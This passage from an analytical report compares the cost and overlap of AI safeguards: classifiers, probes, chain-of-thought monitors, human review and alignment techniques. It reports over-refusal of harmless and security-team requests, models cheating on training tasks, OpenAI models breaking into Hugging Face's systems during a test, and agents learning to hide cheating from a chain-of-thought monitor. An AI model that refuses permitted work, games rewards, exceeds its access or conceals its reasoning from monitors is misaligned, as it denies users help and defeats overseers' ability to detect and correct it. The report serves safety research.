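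In the third system, the screen passed on only about 10% of traffic but accounted for about 77% of the total cost, because it was a model a third the size of the filter and read all the traffic. Replacing it with a probe removed most of that cost. The researchers calculate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

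The paper's headline figure is a 40-fold reduction in computing cost relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four systems. The reduction is about 29-fold relative to the first system. Ordinary engineering also contributed, since updating the exchange classifier alone cut its cost to a third of the original.

None of these numbers gives the cost as a share of running the guarded model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the research, puts that share at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The percentage depends on the model, because the same classifier adds proportionally less to the cost of running a larger one.

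A staged design does not guarantee a low cost. OpenAI monitors its most capable models during training and testing for signs of unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. Detectors read the model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it monitors, though the figure varies substantially between workloads. If the detectors use almost no computing and the investigators use as much per token as the model they watch, 20% would mean that the investigators re-read a fifth of all tokens. The gap between Anthropic's 1% and OpenAI's 20% doesn't show that one company is more efficient than the other, because OpenAI's investigators have a harder job than Anthropic's filter,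 examining long sequences of actions as well as text.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Adding the 2025 paper's classifiers to the model raised its refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, so another sample could easily have given 0.3 or 0.5 points.

The rate also depends on what the classifiers have to block. The 0.38 figure is for chemical weapons only. With rules written for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same method refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. An earlier prototype with similarly broad rules refused about 44%, which would make a product almost unusable.

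Sharma and colleagues report that people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break the prototype, and that nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions. Anthropic tested the version with the 0.38-point increase using automated attacks instead, and it blocked more than 95% of them. Quoting the 3,000 hours alongside the 0.38-point increase would therefore wrongly imply that both figures describe the same version.

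Anthropic says that its newest system refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, 87% less than the original. But the original rate was a share of conversations, which can each contain several queries, while the new one is a share of queries in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the table above, the researchers' own version of the older system refuses 0.073%. The newest system's rate is 32% lower than that, but slightly higher than the rates of the two systems before it.

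### Lost capability

Safety training can make a model worse at other work, a loss that researchers call the safety tax. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer:

Safety tax = reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after it, or zero if the score did not fall

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained s1.1-7B, a small open model, on three published sets of safety examples and tested it on mathematics, science and general knowledge. They suspected that the examples hurt its performance because other models had written them in a style unlike its own, so they had s1.1-7B rephrase the examples and repeated the training with the new versions.

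| Safety examples | Reasoning score, original examples | Safety score, original examples | Reasoning score, rephrased examples | Safety score, rephrased examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 38.3% | – | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 99.5% | 48.7% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 98.4% | 44.1% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 98.4% | 42.3% | 98.4% |

All three original sets made the model very safe by this measure, but the tax ranged from 17 to 39 points. Rephrasing helped a lot with two of the sets but only a little with STAR-1.

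Sun and colleagues also tested STAR-1, on a different model with 7 billion parameters, and found an average tax of only 4 points. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tests, but both groups used MATH-500, where STAR-1 lowered the score of Xie and colleagues' model by 27 points and that of Sun and colleagues' model by 2.4. The safety examples were the same, so the tax must depend heavily on the model or on how the researchers trained it. A developer therefore could not rely on a published figure for STAR-1 to predict the tax on its own model.

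Sun and colleagues propose a method that removes from each safety update the part that would reduce reasoning performance, and they say it effectively eliminates the tax. Their 7-billion-parameter model's average score across five tests fell by 0.7 points, about as much as one more wrong answer on the 30-question mathematics competition among them would lower it. Two other small models improved slightly. On DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, the score on a general knowledge test fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

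The method had another cost, however. Sun and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Before safety training it refused about 5% of them, and afterwards it refused 48%. Extra training on harmless examples brought this down to 22%, but the safety score fell from 99% to 96%. Judging by the safety scores, the small reasoning tax belongs to the version that refuses 48%. (These rates are far above Anthropic's because the prompts are deliberately difficult.)

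A safety tax may also look low because of the tests researchers chose. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in an experiment in which Claude devised ways to correct alignment failures. Methods were rejected only if they reduced capabilities on a predetermined list, so the accepted ones may have damaged others.

### Staff and delay

Developers' 2026 statements about staff and delay give numbers of people and weeks, but no prices. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in an effort that began in early April. It also paused most new product features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. Anthropic doesn't say how long each person stayed, but if all 150 stayed for three months, the effort took about 37 person-years.

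For about a month, Anthropic also froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards for success. It flagged more than 10% of them for faults, including ways to earn the reward without doing the task. In February it had discarded three days of training after a model learned to cheat in this way. Anthropic would probably have incurred some of this cost even without any concern for safety, because a model that cheats on its tasks is also a worse product.

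In July, during a test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI says the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but does not give a figure.

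These costs are hard to assign to any one safeguard. During the two weeks, OpenAI was strengthening the isolation of its research computers, testing that isolation and extending its monitoring. Doing the three jobs separately would not have tripled the delay, and dropping one would not necessarily have shortened it by a third.

### Costs that developers leave out

The percentages for computing cover only the running of a safeguard. A classifier's developer first has to generate training examples, train the classifier and pay people to attack it. Anthropic paid $95,000 to the participants in its first programme of attacks. A levelized cost would spread these sums over all the requests the classifier screened before a newer one replaced it. OpenAI's 20% also leaves out the staff who respond to urgent alerts, who are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an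 alert is false.

The burden of a wrongful refusal falls on users. Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, calls this burden the "safety penalty" when it falls on teams that defend organisations against hackers. These teams ask models to take apart malicious software or explain how an attack works, and a model may refuse because the request looks like preparation for an attack. An analyst then has to do the work by hand. Talos says that after the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company's usual cloud model refused to help with the investigation, and switching to an open model, GLM-5.2, delayed the response.

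Talos does not say how long the delay was or estimate the penalty in hours or dollars. Cisco sells security products to the kinds of teams Talos describes, so it has a commercial interest in persuading them that they need more control over their AI tools. The complaint is still plausible, and each team could check it by counting refusals, as Talos advises. Teams that want to avoid refusals can run their own model or keep one in reserve, but they then pay for the hardware and expertise, and none of that appears in the developer's accounts.

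An average refusal rate can hide how often such users are refused. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. If a classifier refused 0.05% of all requests, and all of those refusals fell on the 1% of requests that concern chemistry, it would refuse 5% of chemistry requests.

### No common unit

A power plant's costs are all measured in dollars, but a safeguard's costs are measured in percentages of computing, shares of requests, points on a test and weeks of delay. A developer could convert some of these to dollars, but it would still have no metered output, like a plant's megawatt-hours, to divide the total by.

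The drop in the share of attacks that succeed is a poor measure of harm prevented, because it depends on which attacks are tested. In the 2025 paper's automated tests, Anthropic's classifiers cut the share from 86% to 4.4%. Dividing the 23.7% of extra computing by that reduction of about 82 points gives 0.29% per point. Sharma and colleagues also tested on attacks that people had written against the prototype. Only about 14% of those succeeded even without classifiers, probably because the attackers had changed the questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful. With classifiers, 0.5% or fewer succeeded. If the extra computing was again 23.7%, each point took about 1.7%, six times as much, because the second set of attacks left the classifiers less to prevent.

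Neither set shows how often real users attempt such attacks or what they would do with the answers. Both matter because a classifier that blocks 95% of attacks prevents no harm in a month when nobody who would misuse the answers attempts an attack.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* provides something like a small version of Lazard's ranking, but it compares only four versions of one developer's classifiers and does not include refusal training or human review. The newest system's robustness score of 0.00505 is less precise than it looks, because it comes from a single vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. A second vulnerability would have doubled the score and put the system behind two of the others. The four systems also guarded different models, and the researchers changed the questions and the bounties as testing went on.

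The table doesn't show which system is better, even if the newest is no less robust than the one before it. The newest needs much less computing but refuses 14 more queries in every 100,000. If the first system in the table adds 23.7% to inference, as the 2025 system did, the newest saves enough computing on those 100,000 queries to answer about 5,800 more. That is one extra refusal for every 400 or so additional queries the saved computing could answer. The trade is probably worthwhile if the refused user is a student who can look the answer up elsewhere, but not if the user is a doctor treating someone for poisoning.

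## Do AI safeguards affect one another and fail together?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says of defence in depth that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". A layer's worth depends largely on how often it fails when the others do.

### The arithmetic of joint failure

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare two extremes. Suppose a developer has ten safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten, and harm occurs only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, meaning that one failure makes no other more or less likely, the chances multiply and all ten fail one time in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail one time in ten, so nine of the safeguards add no protection.

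Real safeguards presumably fall somewhere between. Engineers use the term common-cause failure for the failure of several protections at once for one shared reason, and they often estimate it with the beta-factor model. Let p be the chance that each of two safeguards fails, and β the share of those failures that have a common cause:

Joint failure rate ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the chance that a common cause disables both safeguards. The second is the chance that each fails for its own reasons on the same occasion. For ten safeguards the exponent becomes 10. The table uses p = 0.1.

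| β | Two safeguards | Ten safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.0000000001 |
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| 0.8 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Even a small β raises the failure rate far above the figure in the first row. At β = 0.1, the second safeguard cuts the rate from 10% to 1.8%, but the next eight only bring it down to 1%. More safeguards of the same kind can't reduce it further, because the common cause disables them all. Halving β would halve the remaining rate. The model is too pessimistic for a varied set of safeguards, since a real common cause may disable only some of them.

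### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai tried to work out which alignment techniques share weaknesses. They chose seven techniques and seven "failure modes", conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They reasoned through each combination, drawing on published research.

Three of the techniques train a model on a supervisor's judgement of its work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that people prefer, RLAIF uses feedback from another AI that follows written principles, and weak-to-strong training has a weaker supervisor teach a stronger model. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds the internal activity associated with a concept such as honesty and alters it. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but pursue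 no goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can do, and developers train a stronger system on the combined result.

In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable.

| Failure mode | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
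| Developers won't accept the cost or lost performance | no | no | no | unclear | no | yes | yes |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | unclear | no |
| Models learn early to feign good behaviour | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| AI systems collude | no | yes | yes | yes | no | unclear | no |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
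| Judging work is no easier than doing it | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

Dung and Mai list the same weaknesses for RLAIF and weak-to-strong training, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion. Developers can add these three techniques to their current training methods more cheaply than the others. Debate and representation engineering share only the last weakness, so Dung and Mai consider them a promising combination, although it is an open question whether debate works in practice. They tentatively conclude that many failure modes are shared, which would make catastrophic risk higher than the result of the multiplication. They also think researchers should often prefer a technique that fails under different conditions from the others to a more reliable one that fails when the others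 do.

Dung and Mai call their conceptual analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". A "yes" in their table means that a technique could fail in some condition, with no estimate of how often, so nobody can calculate β from the table. Some entries are doubtful because the paper's text differs from them. The text describes iterated amplification as possibly prone to deception and collusion, and lists extreme capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI. The analysis also leaves out monitoring. Developers may not be able to combine all seven techniques, since Scientist AI would need a new design and training method.

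### Models that make the same mistakes

Many safeguards are themselves language models, and using models from different companies may not make their failures independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a public leaderboard with answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, the average across pairs was 42%, compared with 13% if they had chosen at random. On a second leaderboard, with answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

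Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, but models from different companies could also make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design. Replacing two mediocre classifiers with two excellent ones may therefore raise β, even though each fails less often.

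These percentages are only indirect evidence about safeguards, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. A classifier that can only allow or block a request has just one possible wrong answer, so two classifiers that are both wrong about a request always give the same answer. More direct evidence would be how often two classifiers are wrong about the same requests.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured something closer to this. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they are wrong on exactly the same items. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number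 of independent votes, with k for the number of judges:

Effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation]

The nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%) and far below the roughly 94% that Kohli calculated for independent judges.

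A third of the items came from those that people disagreed on most, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But Kohli also got 2.0 effective votes in a different test, where judges picked the better of two answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.5 votes, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 votes. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. If all 21 had come from different families, the formula would still give 2.7 votes.

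Safeguards can stop more harmful requests when any one of them can block a request than when they decide by majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, though with 15 models guessing among a few options, one will sometimes be right by luck. If each question were a harmful request and a right answer meant blocking it, the vote would let through 15.7% of the requests, while a rule that any model can block would let through 1.6%. Correlated safeguards can therefore still be useful together, but this rule also blocks every harmless request that any one of them mistakes for a harmful one.

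### Judges that favour models like themselves

A monitor can also share blind spots with the model it watches. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine AI judges mark 39 models' answers to difficult questions, without giving the judges the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose pattern of errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, but when the questions were multiple-choice, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues also found that errors become more alike as models become more capable.

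*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour answers from their own family. Judges from four families compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments. A judge that often prefers its own family may only be recognising better answers, so the researchers checked whether the same family's answers did better with a judge from that family than with judges from the other three. They did, by 6.7 percentage points on average. Much of the effect seemed to be linked to familiarity, since judges found text from their own family easier to predict. The judges also changed 55% of their decisions when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

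*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports the same kind of preference in medicine, where judges ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than other judges ranked them.

None of these experiments measured whether a monitor overlooks dangerous behaviour. A judge could rate a related model's prose more highly and still detect that model's attempt to steal data. But the results are a reason to test for shared blind spots when a developer guards a model with a closely related one, as Anthropic did when it built its 2025 input and output classifiers from copies of one smaller Claude model.

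### Measuring safeguards in combination

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tests this directly on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. Of these, 560 were dangerous enough to block. One safeguard was a list of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text of the action. The other four were AI judges, which read the action and gave a verdict.

| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
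|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The number of actions that both the rules and the judge missed was close to what multiplying their miss rates predicts. The two judges both missed almost five times as many actions as the same calculation predicts, which corresponds to a β of about 0.46 in the beta-factor model. Using a judge from another vendor gave no clear improvement.

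Yang then measured each safeguard's marginal contribution, which is the extra harm it prevents when added to those already in place. Across the four possible groups of three judges, adding the rules caught 86 dangerous actions that all three judges had missed, while adding the fourth judge caught only 22. Extra rules for cloud computing reduced the share of dangerous actions that the rule list missed by itself from 13.9% to 11.1%, but added nothing to the combination because the judges were already catching the same actions. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself, but still caught nine that the groups had missed. A safeguard's accuracy when used alone was therefore a poor guide to what it added to the others, which is also a problem for any ranking by cost.

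Nobody was trying to evade these safeguards, and an attacker who knew the rules could word an action so that no rule applied. The rules also missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set of cases they had not been written for. Yang found no sign that the rules and judges fail together, but had too little data to establish that they fail independently.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards on a small open model, using 100 harmful requests and an automated attacker that adapted to each safeguard. When they ran the attack several times on the model with no safeguards, the results had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. Leaving out the strongest safeguard, a classifier with 8 billion parameters, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ran from 0.49 to 0.65. No pair of safeguards was distinguishable from the level without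 safeguards, so these correlations are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

Much of the correlation arose because some requests were more likely than others to be answered, whichever safeguards were used. When Alotaibi and Ahmed allowed for this, the average correlation between the weaker safeguards fell from 0.59 to 0.17. Yang similarly attributed between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint failures to difficult cases, depending on the method. The cause of the correlation doesn't change how often harm gets through, but it does affect which remedy will work. Replacing a classifier with one of another design won't help much if the same requests get past every design.

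Of the seven safeguards, the strong classifier cut the attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six had no detectable effect. A second kind of attack got past the same classifier 19% of the time. A safeguard's value and its overlap with the others can therefore change with the attacker.

### Evidence that an attacker can copy

Safeguards would still share some limits even if every classifier worked perfectly. A security consultant and an intruder may both ask a model to analyse the same flaw in a program. The intruder can copy the consultant's wording, claim the same job and answer any questions the same way. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026) proves that this copying sets a minimum on how much help the intruder gets.

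The proof concerns tasks in which every answer that helps a legitimate user also gives an attacker some help. If the two people look identical, the safeguards have to treat them alike, and the developer can only decide how helpful to be to both. The paper defines the minimum as follows:

Γ(q) = the least average help to an attacker, among all mixtures of answers worth at least q on average to a legitimate user

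The paper gives four possible answers to the request about the flaw. The values here are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Value to the consultant | Value to the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Advice on protection only | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Explanation of the flaw | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Complete method of attack | 1.0 | 0.9 |

If the developer wants the consultant to get a value of at least 0.6, the intruder gets at least 0.3. For the consultant to get 0.8, the best policy is to give the explanation half the time and the complete method the other half, which gives the intruder 0.6.

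By the theorem, no set of safeguards relying on copyable evidence can guarantee that an intruder gets less help than Γ(q), however many questions it asks. The intruder can imitate the consultant exactly and receive the same mixture of answers, which by definition provides at least that much help. The developer can keep the help down to Γ(q) by offering everyone the best mixture and ignoring the conversation. Refusal training, an input classifier, an output classifier and a person reading the conversation all share this limit if they see only what an intruder can imitate.

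Evidence that is hard to copy can lower the minimum. A trusted credential would do so if attackers could not obtain it and it predicted how people use the answers. The paper presents the choice as a trilemma in which a developer can't have useful capability, reliable safety and open access together.

The result is a worst case, and it measures how much help an attacker gets, not how much harm follows. Many real attackers will imitate a professional badly, and classifiers can stop them. The minimum may also be small if a model can give answers that are much more useful for defence than for attack. The theorem covers users who hide their purpose, so it does not apply to a monitor that watches for misbehaviour by the model itself.

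### When one safeguard changes another

A safeguard can also change how well others work. Yang's judges could refer an action to a person instead of allowing or blocking it, and one judge did so for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. That judge misses only 1.4% of dangerous actions if a reviewer stops all 47, but 9.8% if there is no reviewer. Human review and a cautious judge are therefore worth more together, much like solar panels and batteries. Placing a cheap screen before an expensive classifier also helps, though mostly by lowering cost.

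Combined safeguards can also perform worse than tests of each one suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured their seven safeguards one at a time and estimated that the full set would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts. It refused 83%. The set was also less safe than estimated wherever the researchers had enough data to compare. This is probably because some safeguards alter the request or the model's instructions, so later safeguards receive different input than they did when tested alone. Changing the order of the seven could also change the results.

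The effectiveness of a probe, a safeguard that reads a model's internal activity, also depends on the model. Against one kind of attack, the same type of probe blocked none of the prompts on the researchers' main model and 49% on a second model with stronger safety training. The models differ in other ways, so the training may not explain the gap, but a developer who retrains a model can't assume that an old probe will work as before.

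Training a model against its own monitor could be more harmful. A monitor can check a reasoning model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) for signs of cheating. OpenAI finds this reasoning generally easy to monitor today. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper by its researchers, reports that agents found more complex and harder-to-detect ways to cheat as the company scaled up reinforcement learning. A developer might then be tempted to lower the model's reward whenever the monitor finds a suspicious thought. But the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it.

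Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 10,000 tasks and the monitor catches 90 of those cases, missing 10. After training against the monitor, the model cheats on 60 tasks but usually conceals its intention, and the monitor catches only 18. The number of unnoticed cases has risen from 10 to 42, even though the 80% fall in alarms looks like a success.

To avoid this, OpenAI said in September 2026 that it keeps the chain of thought from automated graders, the models that score work during training. This separation is easy to get wrong. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while training its Mythos model. The same technical error had affected two earlier models. OpenAI made a similar mistake with some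 of its recent models. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that its mistake had not damaged monitoring. The risk probably depends on how strongly and how long the training rewards clean-looking thoughts.

Hiding the chain of thought from graders may not be enough to keep it useful for monitoring. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes an experiment that penalised a model for using the word "detector" in its answer, but not in its reasoning. If the word also became rarer in the reasoning, the penalty had spilled over. The title indicates that training on answers alone can have this effect, so an output classifier used as a grader could weaken a chain-of-thought monitor even if the two never interact.

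Because these relationships can change with each new model, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends remeasuring the correlation between a system and its checker after every update, separately for each kind of fault. A checker may be independent on one kind of software flaw and correlated on another. Developers who use another company's model as a judge may not know when to repeat the test. In Yang's study, the provider answered 50 of one judge's 112 batches with a different version of the model than Yang expected, and for 36 of those 50, the only sign of the change was a field recording which version had replied.

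## Would a cost per safeguard mislead as levelized cost did?

Ranking safeguards by standalone cost goes wrong when the safeguards miss the same attacks. In an example with invented numbers, a developer faces 1,000 harmful attempts a month and can choose among three safeguards. A and B are classifiers trained on similar examples, and C is a team of people who review suspicious accounts. Costs are in arbitrary units.

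| Safeguards in use | Cost | Attempts stopped | Attempts let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 900 | 100 |
| B | 1.5 | 900 | 100 |
| C | 2 | 700 | 300 |
| A and B | 2.5 | 920 | 80 |
| A and C | 3 | 970 | 30 |
| B and C | 3.5 | 970 | 30 |
| All three | 4.5 | 976 | 24 |

A and B each miss 100 attempts, but 80 of these are the same, so adding B to A stops only 20 more. C misses 30% of attempts whether or not the classifiers catch them, so it stops 70 of the 100 that A misses. The next table shows each safeguard's cost per hundred attempts stopped.

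| Safeguard | Cost per 100 when used alone | Cost per 100 when added to A | Cost per 100 when added to the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | – | 16.7 |
| B | 0.17 | 7.5 | 25.0 |
| C | 0.29 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

C has the highest standalone cost, more than two and a half times A's. But for a developer that already has A, stopping 100 further attempts would cost 2.9 with C and 7.5 with B.

Joskow points out a similar mistake in climate policy, where analysts rank low-carbon technologies from lowest to highest levelized cost and treat the ranking as a supply curve for cutting emissions. A developer with a budget of 3 who bought safeguards this way would choose A and then B, leaving 0.5 unspent and letting 80 attempts through. The same budget would have paid for A and C, which let 30 through.

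The reversal depends on how many misses A and B share. B is the cheaper addition to A if the two classifiers share fewer than 48 of their 100 misses. In Yang's tests, two AI judges shared about half of theirs, which would put B and C almost level, with C slightly ahead. The invented overlap of 80 is well above that, and at the measured overlap the standalone ranking would be unhelpful rather than badly wrong. The assumption that C fails independently matters less, because C could miss 73 of the 100 attempts that A misses and still be a cheaper addition than B.

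If all three safeguards failed independently, the standalone ranking would be correct. Each safeguard would stop the same share of the attempts that reached it as it stops alone, so adding it to others would raise every cost per 100 by the same factor. A and B together would let only 10 attempts through, and adding B to A would cost 1.7 per 100, still less than C. The error in the ranking therefore comes from the overlap, because diminishing returns alone would make every standalone figure too low without changing which safeguard is cheapest.

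Cheap safeguards may share more failure modes than expensive ones. Dung and Mai trace the shared weaknesses of the cheapest alignment techniques partly to their reliance on the standard training process, which makes them cheap to add but also exposes them to the same failures. If that is right, a ranking by cost would tend to select safeguards that fail together. One exception is representation engineering, which Dung and Mai describe as low-cost but which has fewer failure modes than the other cheap techniques.

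### Dividing the credit fairly

One possible repair is to divide the 976 stopped attempts fairly among the three safeguards and then calculate a cost per 100 from each one's share. The best-known rule for doing this is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for games in which players cooperate. A safeguard's Shapley value is its contribution averaged over all the orders in which the developer could add the safeguards:

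Shapley value of i = (1 ÷ n!) × Σ [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of safeguards, n! is the number of possible orders (six for three safeguards), S is the set already in place when i is added, and v is the number of attempts that a set stops. The sum covers every order.

| Order of adding | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 900 | 20 | 56 |
| A, C, B | 900 | 6 | 70 |
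| B, A, C | 20 | 900 | 56 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 900 | 70 |
| C, A, B | 270 | 6 | 700 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 270 | 700 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 350 | 350 | 275 |

*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) states Shapley's theorem that the Shapley value is the only rule with four properties. The credits add up to the total. Players who contribute equally in every combination get equal credit. A player who never contributes anything gets none. If the developer runs two separate tests, a player's credits from the two add up to its credit from the combined results. These properties are reasonable requirements for sharing a reward.

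Shapley values do not help much with deciding what to buy. Dividing each safeguard's cost by its Shapley value gives 0.29 per 100 for A, 0.43 for B and 0.73 for C, the same order as the standalone ranking. Yet removing C from the full set would let 56 more attempts through, while removing B would let through only 6 more.

B gets so much credit because two of the six orders put it first, where it stops 900 attempts. Those orders don't apply to a developer that already uses A. *Feature Importance* (2023) makes a similar objection to Shapley values in statistics, where researchers use them to measure how much each variable contributes to a prediction. It questions why a variable's importance in one model should depend on every smaller model that someone could have built instead. If the developer treats A as fixed and averages only the two orders that begin with it, B gets 13 and C gets 63. Their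 costs are then 11.5 and 3.2 per 100, which ranks them correctly. But each developer needs its own calculation, because developers start with different safeguards.

Electricity researchers have tried other ways of dividing credit. Cantor, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Advanced Capacity Accreditation of Future Energy System Resources with Deep Uncertainties*, build on the "Delta method", which shares out a grid's firm capacity among its plants. It starts with what each plant would add if it came last. These amounts usually add up to less than the total, so the method divides the remainder in proportion to the gap between what each plant adds when it comes first and when it comes last. Applied to the three safeguards, the method gives:

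| Safeguard | Added when first | Added when last | Delta credit | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 6 | 340 | 350 |
| B | 900 | 6 | 340 | 350 |
| C | 700 | 56 | 296 | 275 |
| Total | 2,500 | 68 | 976 | 976 |

The two rules give C different amounts of credit, although both divide exactly 976 attempts and both make C the most expensive per 100. The column for safeguards added last tells a buyer what they need to know, but it totals only 68, so it can't be used to divide the credit. Grid operators face the same choice, according to an article in Utility Dive. For one type of plant, marginal credits encourage efficient investment, while average credits add up to the total. Cantor and colleagues report that PJM and New York's grid operator switched from average to marginal credits in 2024, and New England's plans to do so in 2028.

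Machine-learning researchers have tested whether Shapley values help with a very similar choice. "Data Shapley" scores each training example by how much it improves a model, and developers can then keep the highest-scoring examples. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, prove that this can do no better than choosing examples at random unless the measure of performance meets certain conditions. They show that the scores do select the best examples for one type of measure, in which each example contributes a fixed amount and performance depends only on the sum of those amounts and never falls as the sum rises.

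Safeguards that fail independently meet this condition. Their miss rates multiply, so the logarithms of those rates add up, and the number of attempts stopped rises with the size of that sum. Shapley values would therefore identify the best two of three independent safeguards, but the safeguards' standalone success rates would too. When A and B overlap, Shapley values select them as the best pair, although they are the worst of the three possible pairs. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) proposes combining the components of the Shapley value non-linearly, which implies that the simple average discards something that matters for selection.

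Marginal contributions can mislead too if a developer uses them for more than one decision at a time. Suppose stopping 100 attempts is worth 5 units of cost to the developer, and separate teams run classifiers A and B. Each team can see that closing its own classifier would save at least 1 unit and let through only 6 more attempts, a loss of 0.3. If both teams close their classifiers, the developer saves 2.5 units but lets through 276 more attempts, a loss of 13.8. *Feature Importance* describes the same kind of distortion in measures that remove one variable at a time. When two variables are strongly correlated, each can look unimportant because the other remains. Fair division would at least show the two teams that their classifiers are valuable together. It suits joint decisions, such as dividing a bonus or a shared budget, better than a decision about what to add next.

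### Five flaws and their counterparts

The overlap between A and B resembles one of the problems with levelized cost. The other problems have counterparts as well.

| Problem | In electricity | Among safeguards |
|---|---|---|
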